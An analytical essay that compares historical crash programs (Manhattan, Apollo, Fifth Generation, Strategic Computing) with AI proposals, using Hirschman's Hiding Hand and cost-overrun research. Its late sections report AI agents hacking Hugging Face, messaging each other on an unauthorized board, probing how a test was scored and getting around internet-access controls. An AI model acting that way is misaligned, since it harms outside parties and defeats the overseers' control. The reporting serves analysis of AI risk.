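The most accurate early estimate of the cost of a Moon landing came in December 1960, when Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser told the cabinet that it might cost 26 to 38 billion dollars. Seamans, who was general manager of NASA, the American space agency, at the time, recalls in *Project Apollo* (2005) that people sighed and someone joked that the scientists would want to go to the planets next. Eisenhower, who didn't want a Moon landing, asked what the best space program for one billion dollars would be. *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (Dreier, 2019) puts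 the cost of Apollo at 25.8 billion dollars, almost exactly the lower figure.

NASA's own people were more optimistic. Keith Glennan, who headed the agency under Eisenhower, estimated 15 billion dollars in November 1960 and wanted clearer reasons for going to the Moon before spending it, according to Apollo Explorer's copy of *Chariots for Apollo*, an official NASA history. In February 1961 a group under NASA's George Low estimated 7 billion and a landing between 1968 and 1971, and thought no inventions or breakthroughs were necessary. Its dates were right, but Seamans notes that it left out the Gemini flights, on which astronauts would practice for the Moon, and allowed far too little for buildings and operations.

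In March 1961 John F. Kennedy agreed to pay for bigger rockets but not for the new spacecraft NASA wanted. On April 12 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Eight days later Kennedy asked his vice president, Lyndon Johnson, whether there was any space program in which the United States could win, and what it would cost. Johnson answered that an accelerated program would need about a billion dollars more a year for ten years. James Webb, NASA's new administrator, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, recommended a Moon landing. They warned that it would cost a great deal and that the Soviets might well get there first.

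Kennedy told Congress on May 25 that no space project of the period would be "so difficult or expensive to accomplish" as a Moon landing. He asked for an additional 531 million dollars for space as a whole in the first year and an estimated seven to nine billion more over the next five, but gave no total for Apollo. Three weeks after the speech, William Fleming's group finished NASA's first detailed cost estimate, which listed 1,200 tasks and put the cost of a 1967 landing at 12 billion dollars.

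### The administrator's discount

Webb is supposed to have raised the Apollo cost estimate before he gave it to Congress. *The Man Who Ran the Moon*, Piers Bizony's book about him, tells the story, and *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* summarizes it. The first projections in 1961 came to 10 billion dollars. Webb objected that his staff had assumed everything would work every time, and they raised the figure to 13 billion. He then told Congress that Apollo would cost more than 20 billion. When his staff asked about the figure, he said he had "put an administrator's discount on it".

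Webb quite likely gave Congress a higher figure than his engineers had given him, though his exact words are less certain. The 20 billion dollar figure is not a later invention. *Time* reported it as the stated price while Kennedy's program was still under way, and added that some experts expected 40 billion. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a copy of a NASA history, also gives about 20 billion as the initial estimate. The story that Webb knew better than his engineers may still partly reflect the flattering hindsight that Hirschman warned of.

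Webb raised the Apollo estimate from 13 to 20 billion dollars, an increase of 54 percent. Reference class forecasting would make the same sort of correction. The program's final cost was 25.8 billion dollars, of which 20.6 billion were direct costs and the rest went on facilities and overheads. The ratio of final to estimated cost is 1.03 if Webb's figure was meant to cover only direct costs, and 1.29 if it was meant to cover everything. If he had passed on the 13 billion estimate, the ratios would have been 1.58 and 1.98.

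Webb also left a margin in the schedule. A draft of Kennedy's speech set the landing for 1967, and Webb telephoned the speechwriter to get it changed. They settled on "within the decade". The astronauts landed in July 1969, two years later than the draft would have promised. In *Interview I* (1969), Webb described the pledge as a president's way of bidding for support and said that the people responsible for the program had thought of it differently.

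This is the reverse of a Hiding Hand, since Webb made Apollo look harder to the people who had to approve it than it looked to his engineers. Candor may not have been his only motive. He had run the Bureau of the Budget under President Truman and knew that budgets get cut, and a high first figure protects a program from having to ask for more money later. He also told congressional committees repeatedly that even a small cut would end the chance of landing within the decade. But he took the risk that a high figure would frighten Congress off.

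### What went wrong in Apollo, and whether the price mattered

NASA knew from the start that Soviet rockets could lift about three times as much as its own, and that it needed better information about solar radiation and the Moon's surface. The idea that most helped it overcome its technical problems was one it had first rejected. The engineer John Houbolt wanted to leave part of the spacecraft in orbit around the Moon and send down only a small lander, which would then rejoin it. He urged this plan on Seamans in a letter six days before Kennedy's speech. In June a NASA committee calculated that the plan might halve the weight the rockets had to send toward the Moon, but it preferred other plans because astronauts who failed to rejoin the ship would have no way home. NASA accepted Houbolt's plan about a year later, and never had to build Nova, the giant rocket that Fleming's group had assumed.

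The planners had underestimated a solution they already had, a mistake Hirschman would have recognized. But they weren't stuck when they changed their minds. They found the better plan by arguing over studies before building the hardware, as Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend.

Other problems did appear late. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, Congress first heard that the main launch complex would cost about $400 million, and the estimate later rose to $482 million. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA investigated for a little over two months and redesigned the spacecraft, and no crew flew in it until October 1968. People also learned as they went. Seamans says about 55 percent of NASA's missions achieved their objectives in the early 1960s and 80 percent by the middle of the decade.

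It is unclear whether an accurate estimate would have stopped Apollo. Eisenhower lost interest after hearing one, though he had shown little to begin with. Kennedy learned more about the cost as the program went on. In November 1962 his budget office put Apollo at $16.4 billion through 1967 alone, according to NASA. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before* recounts that by 1963 the probable total was $20 billion to $40 billion, and Webb's request for $5.7 billion in a single year met the first serious resistance in Congress. Congress cut the request by more than 10 percent, and the next spring Webb would say only that a landing within the decade was possible if everything went well.

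Kennedy wavered over the Moon landing. Seattle Astronomy (2015) reports a talk in which the historian John Logsdon said that there was some discussion of relaxing the deadline and that Kennedy spoke openly of going to the Moon with the Soviet Union. Neither Kennedy nor Congress gave up, but by then NASA had awarded the major contracts, so lock-in may partly explain why they persisted. A cost estimate of $26 billion might have stopped Kennedy in March 1961, but probably not in May, six weeks after Gagarin's flight.

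### Two attempts at machine intelligence

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982, after three years of study, and planned for about ten years of work. The engineers wanted to build computers that drew logical inferences and used many processors at once. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa 1993) gives the investment as 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars, with around a hundred young engineers. There is no reliable figure for what the planners first expected to spend, so any ratio of actual to planned cost would be guesswork.

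The engineers did build the machines. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, written in June 1992, the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the speed gained from parallel processing and the demonstration that logic could serve as one framework for designing both machines and software (Bibel 1992). He was a sympathetic judge, since he worked on automated reasoning himself. Hardly anyone else adopted the machines, and Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* describes the results as ignored both in Japan and abroad. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue, however, in *Japan's technology policy* that the government was funding basic research to benefit the international community and never aimed at commercial products.

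The hidden difficulty was that ordinary computers were improving so fast that a special machine for logic had little advantage. From 1993 a two-year follow-on project adapted the project's programming language to ordinary computers, according to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*, and the institute gave its software away before closing in March 1995. This sensible improvisation saved the software but not the machines. A better forecast would probably have stopped the project if officials wanted machines that industry would use, but if they wanted research, even a disappointing answer could have been worth paying for.

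American officials and companies took the Japanese plan as a threat, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began a program of its own. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about 600 million dollars over the first five years on chips, parallel computers, and software for vision, speech and reasoning. DARPA would demonstrate the results in three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic associate to help a fighter pilot, and a system to help manage a battle around an aircraft carrier. Only the first three years had budgets, of 50, 95 and 150 million dollars, and later funding would depend on progress.

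The planners acknowledged "difficult challenges" in general terms and said they believed the goals were achievable. They interlocked the schedules, so the vehicle depended on progress in machine vision, which depended on faster computers. Hirschman might have called this a pseudo-comprehensive program, because the long, orderly list made it look as if people knew how to get a machine to see.

Robert Kahn of DARPA wanted to fund computing research but thought it was rather futile to promise particular uses for technology nobody had yet developed, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, seems to have understood the uncertainty too, but he named the applications because Washington would pay for them. So the sponsors were not as ignorant as Hirschman's planners. Unlike Willie Brown, they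 had no secret, higher estimate, but they sounded more confident than they were.

DARPA spent over a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks. That is roughly $100 million a year, compared with the planned $120 million. The program stayed within its budget but fell short of its goals. The historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman wrote that DARPA had imagined a machine that would "see, hear, speak, and think like a human", and by the late 1980s it was clear that nobody would build one in time, according to *Strategic Computing Initiative*. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office cut spending on AI, and the program turned toward faster parallel computers. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history, judges the results mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

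Of the four programs, an accurate forecast would most likely have stopped this one, at least in the form DARPA proposed. Few legislators would have paid for a pilot's associate if Cooper had told them the technology was decades away, though they might still have paid for faster computers. DARPA worked through many firms and universities, so it could drop work that disappointed. That limited the loss, but it also meant nobody was forced to keep working on the problem, as Hirschman thought people had to be.

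### The four side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cost estimates | Under $100 million, then $400 million (both 1942) | $7 billion, $12 billion, then about $20 billion to Congress | No reliable figure | About $600 million for five years |
| Expected date | First half of 1945 | By the end of 1969 | About ten years from 1982 | About ten years from 1983 |
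| Difficulties known early | Amount of material, method of making it | Weak rockets, radiation, the Moon's surface | Making many processors reason together | Vision, speech, combining the parts |
| Difficulties found later | Stray neutrons in plutonium, xenon in the reactor | Fatal fire, rising costs | Ordinary computers caught up | Machine intelligence much harder than planned |
| Response | Implosion, spare fuel channels | Redesigned spacecraft | Software moved to ordinary computers | Money moved to parallel computers |
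| Final cost | About $2 billion | $25.8 billion | About $417 million | Over $1 billion in ten years |
| Finished | July 1945 | First landing July 1969 | 1992, with follow-on work to 1995 | 1993 |
| Against its own aims | Built the bomb, too late for Germany | Met | Machines built, little used | Missed its main goals |
| Would an accurate estimate have stopped it? | Probably not | Probably not after Gagarin's flight | Unclear | Probably, in that form |

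The cost ratio is a poor measure of how far these programs underestimated difficulty. It makes the Manhattan Project look worst and shows no problem with Strategic Computing. When a research program has a fixed budget, underestimating the difficulty leaves its sponsors with less than they hoped for rather than a cost overrun. Nor can anyone calculate a benefit ratio for these programs, because nobody forecast the monetary value of a bomb or a Moon landing.

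Only the Manhattan Project clearly began with a huge underestimate and was then rescued by ingenuity. Its sponsor would probably have gone ahead even if he had known the difficulty, so his ignorance gained him little. Strategic Computing fits the Malevolent Hiding Hand best, although DARPA's losses were limited. Apollo fits neither account well, since Webb inflated his engineers' cost estimates and Kennedy said publicly that the project would be difficult.

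### Fear of a rival

Fear of a rival can have the same effect as the ignorance Hirschman described. It can lead a planner who sees a project's full difficulty to accept it when he would otherwise refuse, because the rival makes the goal worth more to him. This seems to be why Kennedy changed his mind about Apollo between March and May of 1961. The project had not become any cheaper or easier, but beating the Soviets had become more important to him.

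The sponsors did overestimate their rivals. In December 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that Germany might well be ahead, but the Germans had already given up on building a bomb in time for the war. In May 1961 Webb and McNamara thought that the Soviets might have begun planning a lunar landing years earlier, but the Soviet government did not approve one until 1964. The Fifth Generation project alarmed Americans far more than its results justified.

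Overrating a rival makes winning seem more valuable, so it works like the exaggerated benefits that Hirschman described. Kennedy and Roosevelt overrated their rivals but had fair warning that the work would be hard. The sponsors of Strategic Computing overrated their rival and also understated the difficulty, which is the combination Hirschman warned against. Rivalry can therefore make it unnecessary to hide a project's difficulty, but it doesn't stop people from overpromising.

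### Four famous programs are not a sample

People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they succeeded, so anyone who uses them to show that crash programs work is selecting on success, as Hirschman did with his projects. The other two programs are in the table because they were about AI. Even in a random sample of four, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

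A proper sample would include programs that failed. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote that he gave up on an atomic bomb in 1942 after his physicists told him he could not count on one for three or four years, so in his case a candid estimate did stop a program. The Soviet Union built a bomb in 1949 with the help of spies, but its N-1 Moon rocket failed in all four launches, and no cosmonaut ever landed on the Moon. In March 1961, two months before he asked Congress for Apollo, Kennedy cancelled the American program to build a nuclear-powered bomber. That program had lasted fifteen years and cost about a billion dollars, and its engineers also had to worry about a Soviet rival.

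## Which account fits proposals for AI crash programs

Several recent proposals for AI programs name the Manhattan Project or Apollo as their model. These programs are young or haven't started, so nobody can use their results yet to test Hirschman's or Flyvbjerg's account. But their sponsors have put in writing how hard they expect the work to be, and by November 2026 some of the difficulties were known.

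Hirschman's name hardly comes up in the debate over AI crash programs. An entry in the *You On AI Encyclopedia*, an online reference work, applies the Hiding Hand to individuals who build things with AI tools. According to the entry, AI shows people the difficulties early, so they don't gain the resilience that used to come from discovering them late. If that is right, AI works against the Hiding Hand in ordinary projects, but the argument has no bearing on whether a government should start a crash program.

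### Four proposals

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commissioners defined as AI that is as good as or better than people at every mental task. They proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-center companies, and a DX rating for the goods involved, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The recommendation included no price, deadline or list of technical difficulties. The commissioners also gave no specific investment strategies, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*.

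President Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a research platform that combines government computers, scientific data and AI models. Trump gave the Department of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order sets no total budget and makes the work depend on funding Congress approves. It doesn't mention any technical obstacles. The Department of Energy then announced a larger goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

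A year later the department had unveiled the platform, and about 15 agencies had committed more than 5 billion dollars, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Companies had added 2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to their models. But both chambers of Congress had rejected a 1.2 billion dollar request for the department's AI and quantum office. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, said that funding was limiting it, that preparing the government's data for AI still needed a huge effort, and that upgrades to scientific instruments weren't finished. He called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor".

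A newer proposal, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), would narrow the mission to cancer. The columnist wants Genesis to cure it before Trump's term ends in January 2029, little more than two years away, and calls this "very doable". A trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether they live longer, and faster computers don't shorten that wait. The columnist treats the companies' contribution as a down payment, Willie Brown's phrase for first budgets, but says openly that more money should follow.

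The column also proposes that the companies commit at least 75 percent of their computing power to running AI systems for users. By one estimate, they now use less than 40 percent for this and the rest for developing new systems. By that estimate, the plan would cut the share for internal work, which includes research on safety as well as on more powerful systems, from more than 60 percent to 25 percent or less.

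OpenAI's plan was different because it was about controlling powerful AI. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised a team that would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of alignment, which here means getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what people intend. It offered the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI was open about the difficulty. It said that it had no solution, that it expected its existing methods to fail on much smarter systems, and that success was not guaranteed.

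| | USCC program | Genesis Mission | Cancer proposal | Superalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | November 2024 | November 2025 | November 2026 | July 2023 |
| Goal | Acquire AGI | Double the productivity of American research | Cure cancer | Control AI much smarter than people |
| Cost | None given | No total; over $5 billion from agencies and $2.5 billion from companies by late 2026 | Companies' share as a "down payment" | 20% of the computing power secured by July 2023 |
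| Date | None given | Within a decade | By January 2029 | Mid-2027 |
| Difficulties admitted at the start | None in the recommendation | None in the order | "Very doable" | No known solution, existing methods would fail |

Flyvbjerg's test can't be run on most of the programs in this table because they have no budget to compare with their final spending. Their benefits are nearly as hard to test. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, Gil says that the country spends a trillion dollars a year on research and development and that Genesis aims to double what it gets for the money. Doubling that in ten years would require productivity to grow by about 7 percent a year.

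Suppose research productivity rose by 1 percent in total instead of 100. If a dollar of research is worth a dollar, the gain would be about 10 billion dollars a year, more than the 7.5 billion that agencies and companies have committed. The program could then pay for itself even though its ratio of actual to forecast benefits would be 0.01, far below the average for any type of project in Flyvbjerg's database. But there is no agreed measure of research productivity, so a sponsor could claim a 1 percent gain whatever happened.

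The 7.5 billion may also understate what is given up for Genesis. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil disputed accounts that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. If some of the money did come from other research, whatever that research would have found is also given up.

### Whether the Manhattan label is pseudo-imitation

The project promoters Hirschman described invoked the Tennessee Valley Authority to reassure people that somebody had done this before. The Manhattan Project is an odd choice for that purpose because it is well known to have been hard. People who invoke it are admitting that the task is difficult and claiming that money and urgency will be enough. The comparison therefore obscures the odds of success more than the size of the task. Someone thinking of the Manhattan Project and Apollo isn't thinking of Strategic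 Computing, which had a similar sense of urgency and missed its main goals.

The comparison also hides differences in the work. Leslie Groves knew what he had to build, and one test in the desert could show whether it worked. Lovely points out in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the commission's definition of AGI contains two different goals, matching people and surpassing the sharpest of them. It is unclear when such a program would be finished. Genesis has no single test either. MeriTalk reported that Gil and the laboratory directors who appeared with him declined to define its success by one outcome.

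The Manhattan Project also differs in that nobody else in the United States was building an atomic bomb in 1942. The project cost roughly 40 billion dollars in today's prices. In 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars, much of it in data centers for AI (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). A government that wants AGI soon would be trying to speed up work that companies already fund on a much larger scale.

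Secrecy would be harder too. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would notice an American crash program for superintelligence and have good reason to sabotage it, for example by attacking its data centers. The commission's label makes this difficulty easy to overlook, because the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany and Japan. A program that rivals can see and disrupt might also make the United States less safe even if the engineers succeeded. Gibbons (2026) likewise warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

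The commission's proposal is partly pseudo-imitation, because it relies on the prestige of a past success without explaining how the new task differs. Trump's comparison is more modest, since he likened Genesis to the Manhattan Project only in urgency and ambition. Genesis covers a long list of problems, from fusion to semiconductors, so it looks more like Hirschman's other device, the pseudo-comprehensive program. Gil's team received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in all 50 states. With that many projects, at least one is bound to succeed, and a sponsor can cite it.

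The long list limits the loss from any one failure, because hundreds of small projects can fail separately. The department also has to review its list of problems every year and report measurable results to the president. Hirschman's Uruguayan report contained nothing similar. Congress decides the funding year by year, so nobody has yet spent so much that the program is too big to abandon.

Overpromising can do harm that doesn't show up in any project's accounts. Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence*, write that computer scientists criticized Strategic Computing as unrealistic from the start, and that its failure led to a long "winter" in which funders abandoned promising lines of research. A sponsor who promises a cure for cancer by 2029 similarly risks the funding for slower medical research.

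Fear of China also helps build support for the commission's proposal. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Lovely searched the 793-page report and found AGI mentioned only in the passages that recommend racing to build it. He claims only that the commission offered no evidence that China is racing, not that it isn't. He compares this to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead until new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four long-range missiles to the Americans' dozens. In the AI chapter of *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), the commission itself judged the United States to be ahead in models, total computing power and advanced chips. Overrating China would make winning seem more valuable than it is, as overrating Germany and the Soviet Union did in the earlier programs.

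### Building more capable systems

The best evidence for optimism about building AI is how often experts have recently underestimated AI. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI compiled to test AI systems. When Epoch launched the set in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of the problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had since corrected errors and reduced the set from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but corrections alone can't explain so large a rise.

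The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded from recent test results that the median expert it surveyed was substantially underestimating progress.

This fits only half of Hirschman's argument, because his planners also underestimate the difficulty. The forecasters, who weren't doing the work, thought it was harder than it proved to be. In the reconstruction of Hirschman's argument, they set the difficulty *D* too high or the value of problem-solving *R* too low, and a test score can't show which. Flyvbjerg's account doesn't fit either, since his planners are too optimistic about results. An overestimate of difficulty can stop a good project, as Hirschman feared, but the remedy is a better forecast, because hiding the difficulty from these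 experts would have corrected their pessimism only by accident.

Test scores are limited evidence because a mathematics problem has a definite answer that the examiners already know, and most useful work doesn't. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the same institute reports that its median expert expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century, under a definition that requires AI to outdo very good professionals in almost every desk job. Those experts could be right about AGI even if they were wrong about mathematics.

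Total capital spending doesn't show how much of its growth is overrun, even though growing budgets seem to support Flyvbjerg. The same four companies invested 410 billion dollars in 2025, so their plans for 2026 were an increase of 77 percent. But an overrun means paying more for the same thing. Suppose a company plans one data center for 100 and then, because customers want more, builds four others at the same price each. It has spent 500 instead of 100, but the cost ratio of each data center is 1.00. If the first one alone had cost 500, the total would be the same, but its cost ratio would be 5.00.

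There is some evidence that demand explains part of it. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth in revenue and usage in a year. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that in early 2026 revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of about eightyfold, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026). The unexpected demand that left the company short of computers is an example of the luck Sawyer described rather than the ingenuity Hirschman described.

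The case for beneficial ignorance is weakest on the point that matters most to Hirschman, the timidity of the planners. Companies that commit hundreds of billions of dollars don't need anyone to hide the difficulties from them. They may well be too confident, like the volunteers in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment. Advocates of a crash program to build AGI would have to show that companies are refusing something worthwhile, and the commission didn't attempt this. Genesis is easier to justify, because companies may neglect scientific work that is useful but unprofitable. The obstacles Gil describes, messy data and old instruments, are also familiar, and people can assess them in advance.

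### Making the systems safe

OpenAI began its superalignment plan with more candor than most crash programs, saying that it had no solution to the problem. The plan was also designed to expose difficulties early rather than wait for them to emerge. The team intended to deliberately train some AI systems to misbehave and then check whether its methods caught them.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it and after both its leaders had left. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power, because the 20 percent applied only to what it had secured by July 2023. If the company's total had then grown tenfold, the team's share would have been 2 percent.

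The plan also lacked the lock-in that Hirschman relied on, since OpenAI could easily abandon superalignment. The company had invested little in the team, no customer was waiting for the result, and it could go on selling its products. Builders of more capable systems, like the Owen Falls electricity board, have expensive equipment that must bring in revenue. This difference in commitment would matter even if the two kinds of work were equally hard. When money and computers are short, a company will tend to solve the problems that stop it from selling and put off the others.

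The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and let it do much of the remaining work. Unlike Hirschman's planners, the team was counting in advance on ingenuity that did not exist yet. In the reconstruction, this means a high value of *R*, so the danger is overrating one's ability to solve problems. The team no longer exists, but OpenAI is pursuing a broader version of the idea. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that by its own measurements it had already built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled person a few days. But people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Such a system might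 do a great deal for safety if it works, or it might mainly speed up the building of more powerful systems, depending on what people assign it to do.

The most serious hidden difficulty so far appeared in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computers, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for others. Townhall reports more than a thousand attackers, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from one another, yet they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

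Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably done it, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

A series of delays followed. In August OpenAI said it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On September 20 an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause other work in which its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits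 in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

These events fit the Malevolent Hiding Hand in that people started something without seeing how it could go wrong, and others suffered the consequences. They fit Flyvbjerg's measure less well, because a two-week training pause is a small delay for a large project and a shelved model may be released later. Nobody has published the incidents' cost as a share of the company's planned spending.

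They also contain a little evidence for Hirschman. The agents' behavior had become an obstacle to releasing products, which OpenAI badly wanted to do, so the company was under pressure to solve a safety problem. It said it would resume the paused training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Superalignment had lacked this kind of pressure. The new safeguards may still not work, and the September episode came after the company had already tightened its controls once.

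GPT-6.1 Astra and Hugging Face are quite different examples of late discovery. Testers found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before its public release, when the company could still withdraw it at moderate expense, much as Frank Gehry finds flaws in his architectural models. In the Hugging Face case, the discovery came after the damage.

We can't infer a failure rate from these cases because only tests that go wrong get news coverage. A list of incidents therefore selects for failure, just as Hirschman's list selected for success. The incidents do show that the difficulty exists and that the people in charge hadn't allowed for it.

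### When the harm falls on others

The rescue Hirschman describes takes time, which the managers at Karnaphuli had. If an AI system causes irreversible harm, such as many deaths, later problem-solving can't make up for it, so *S* in the reconstruction is close to zero however clever the people are. Learning from the failure doesn't save the argument, because the lesson is useful only to people who survive and have another chance.

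OpenAI itself wrote in its 2023 announcement that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could lead to human extinction. Even if that is unlikely, it matters to the argument, because the harm would not be limited, as a railway's cost overrun is, by how much money the sponsors have.

Most of the people at risk are also not the ones who decide. Suppose a company expects a gain of 20 from releasing a system, and there is a 2 percent chance of a hidden fault that would cause harm of 2,000. The company would bear only 100 of that harm, and everybody else would bear the rest. It can release the system at once, or first spend 5 on a test that is sure to find any fault, and then 10 on repairing it if there is one.

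| | Expected result for the company | Expected result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | +17.6 | −20.4 |
| Test, then repair if necessary | +14.8 | +14.8 |

Without the test, the company has a 98 percent chance of gaining 20 and a 2 percent chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 17.6. For everyone together, the possible loss is 2,000 instead of 100, and the average is a loss of 20.4. The company does slightly better by not testing, even though it knows the odds. It is in the same position as the canal directors who decline to hire a geologist. Timidity plays no part, and ignorance helps the company only because others bear most of the loss.

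The figures are invented, and they leave out some reasons for caution. A company can lose customers, face lawsuits or provoke new laws. Its staff may also object. According to Townhall, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter after the Hugging Face incident asking the industry to "pace the frontier". If such pressures raised the company's own share of the loss from 100 to 250, it would expect 14.6 without the test and would prefer to run it. But they would affect its choice only if it expected them before the harm occurred.

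With the six conditions for a benevolent outcome, building capable systems and making them safe come out quite differently:

| Condition | Building capable systems | Making them safe |
|---|---|---|
| The planner underrates his own ability | Unlikely, given what companies invest | No clear sign of it |
| People can solve the difficulty | Often, so far | Unknown for systems much smarter than people |
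| It appears late, but while they can still change something | Usually | Yes for GPT-6.1 Astra, too late for Hugging Face |
| The loss has a limit | Yes, though it may be enormous | Perhaps not |
| The lessons carry over | Yes | Partly, since OpenAI dissolved its team |
| Those who decide bear the cost | Largely | Only in part |

Companies building AI data centers may earn or lose a great deal, but they would probably have started even if they had foreseen the difficulties. The Benevolent Hiding Hand therefore explains little here, although most of its other conditions hold. The Malevolent Hiding Hand could still fit if the data centers cost more than they earn, but it is too early to say.

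For safety, the malevolent account fits better on present evidence, mainly because of the last three conditions. Safety researchers may prove as inventive as the engineers at Los Alamos, but a sponsor who relies on that risks the safety of people who haven't agreed to the risk. Even a planner who badly underrates his own ability would be wrong to want the difficulties hidden here, because he could lose far more from one bad surprise than he would gain from many good ones.

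The people at risk therefore need some way of finding the difficulties before release. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for outside checks on their work. Townhall describes the checkers as evaluators placed inside the laboratories. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so a company that doesn't want to know about the difficulties can still decline to look for them.
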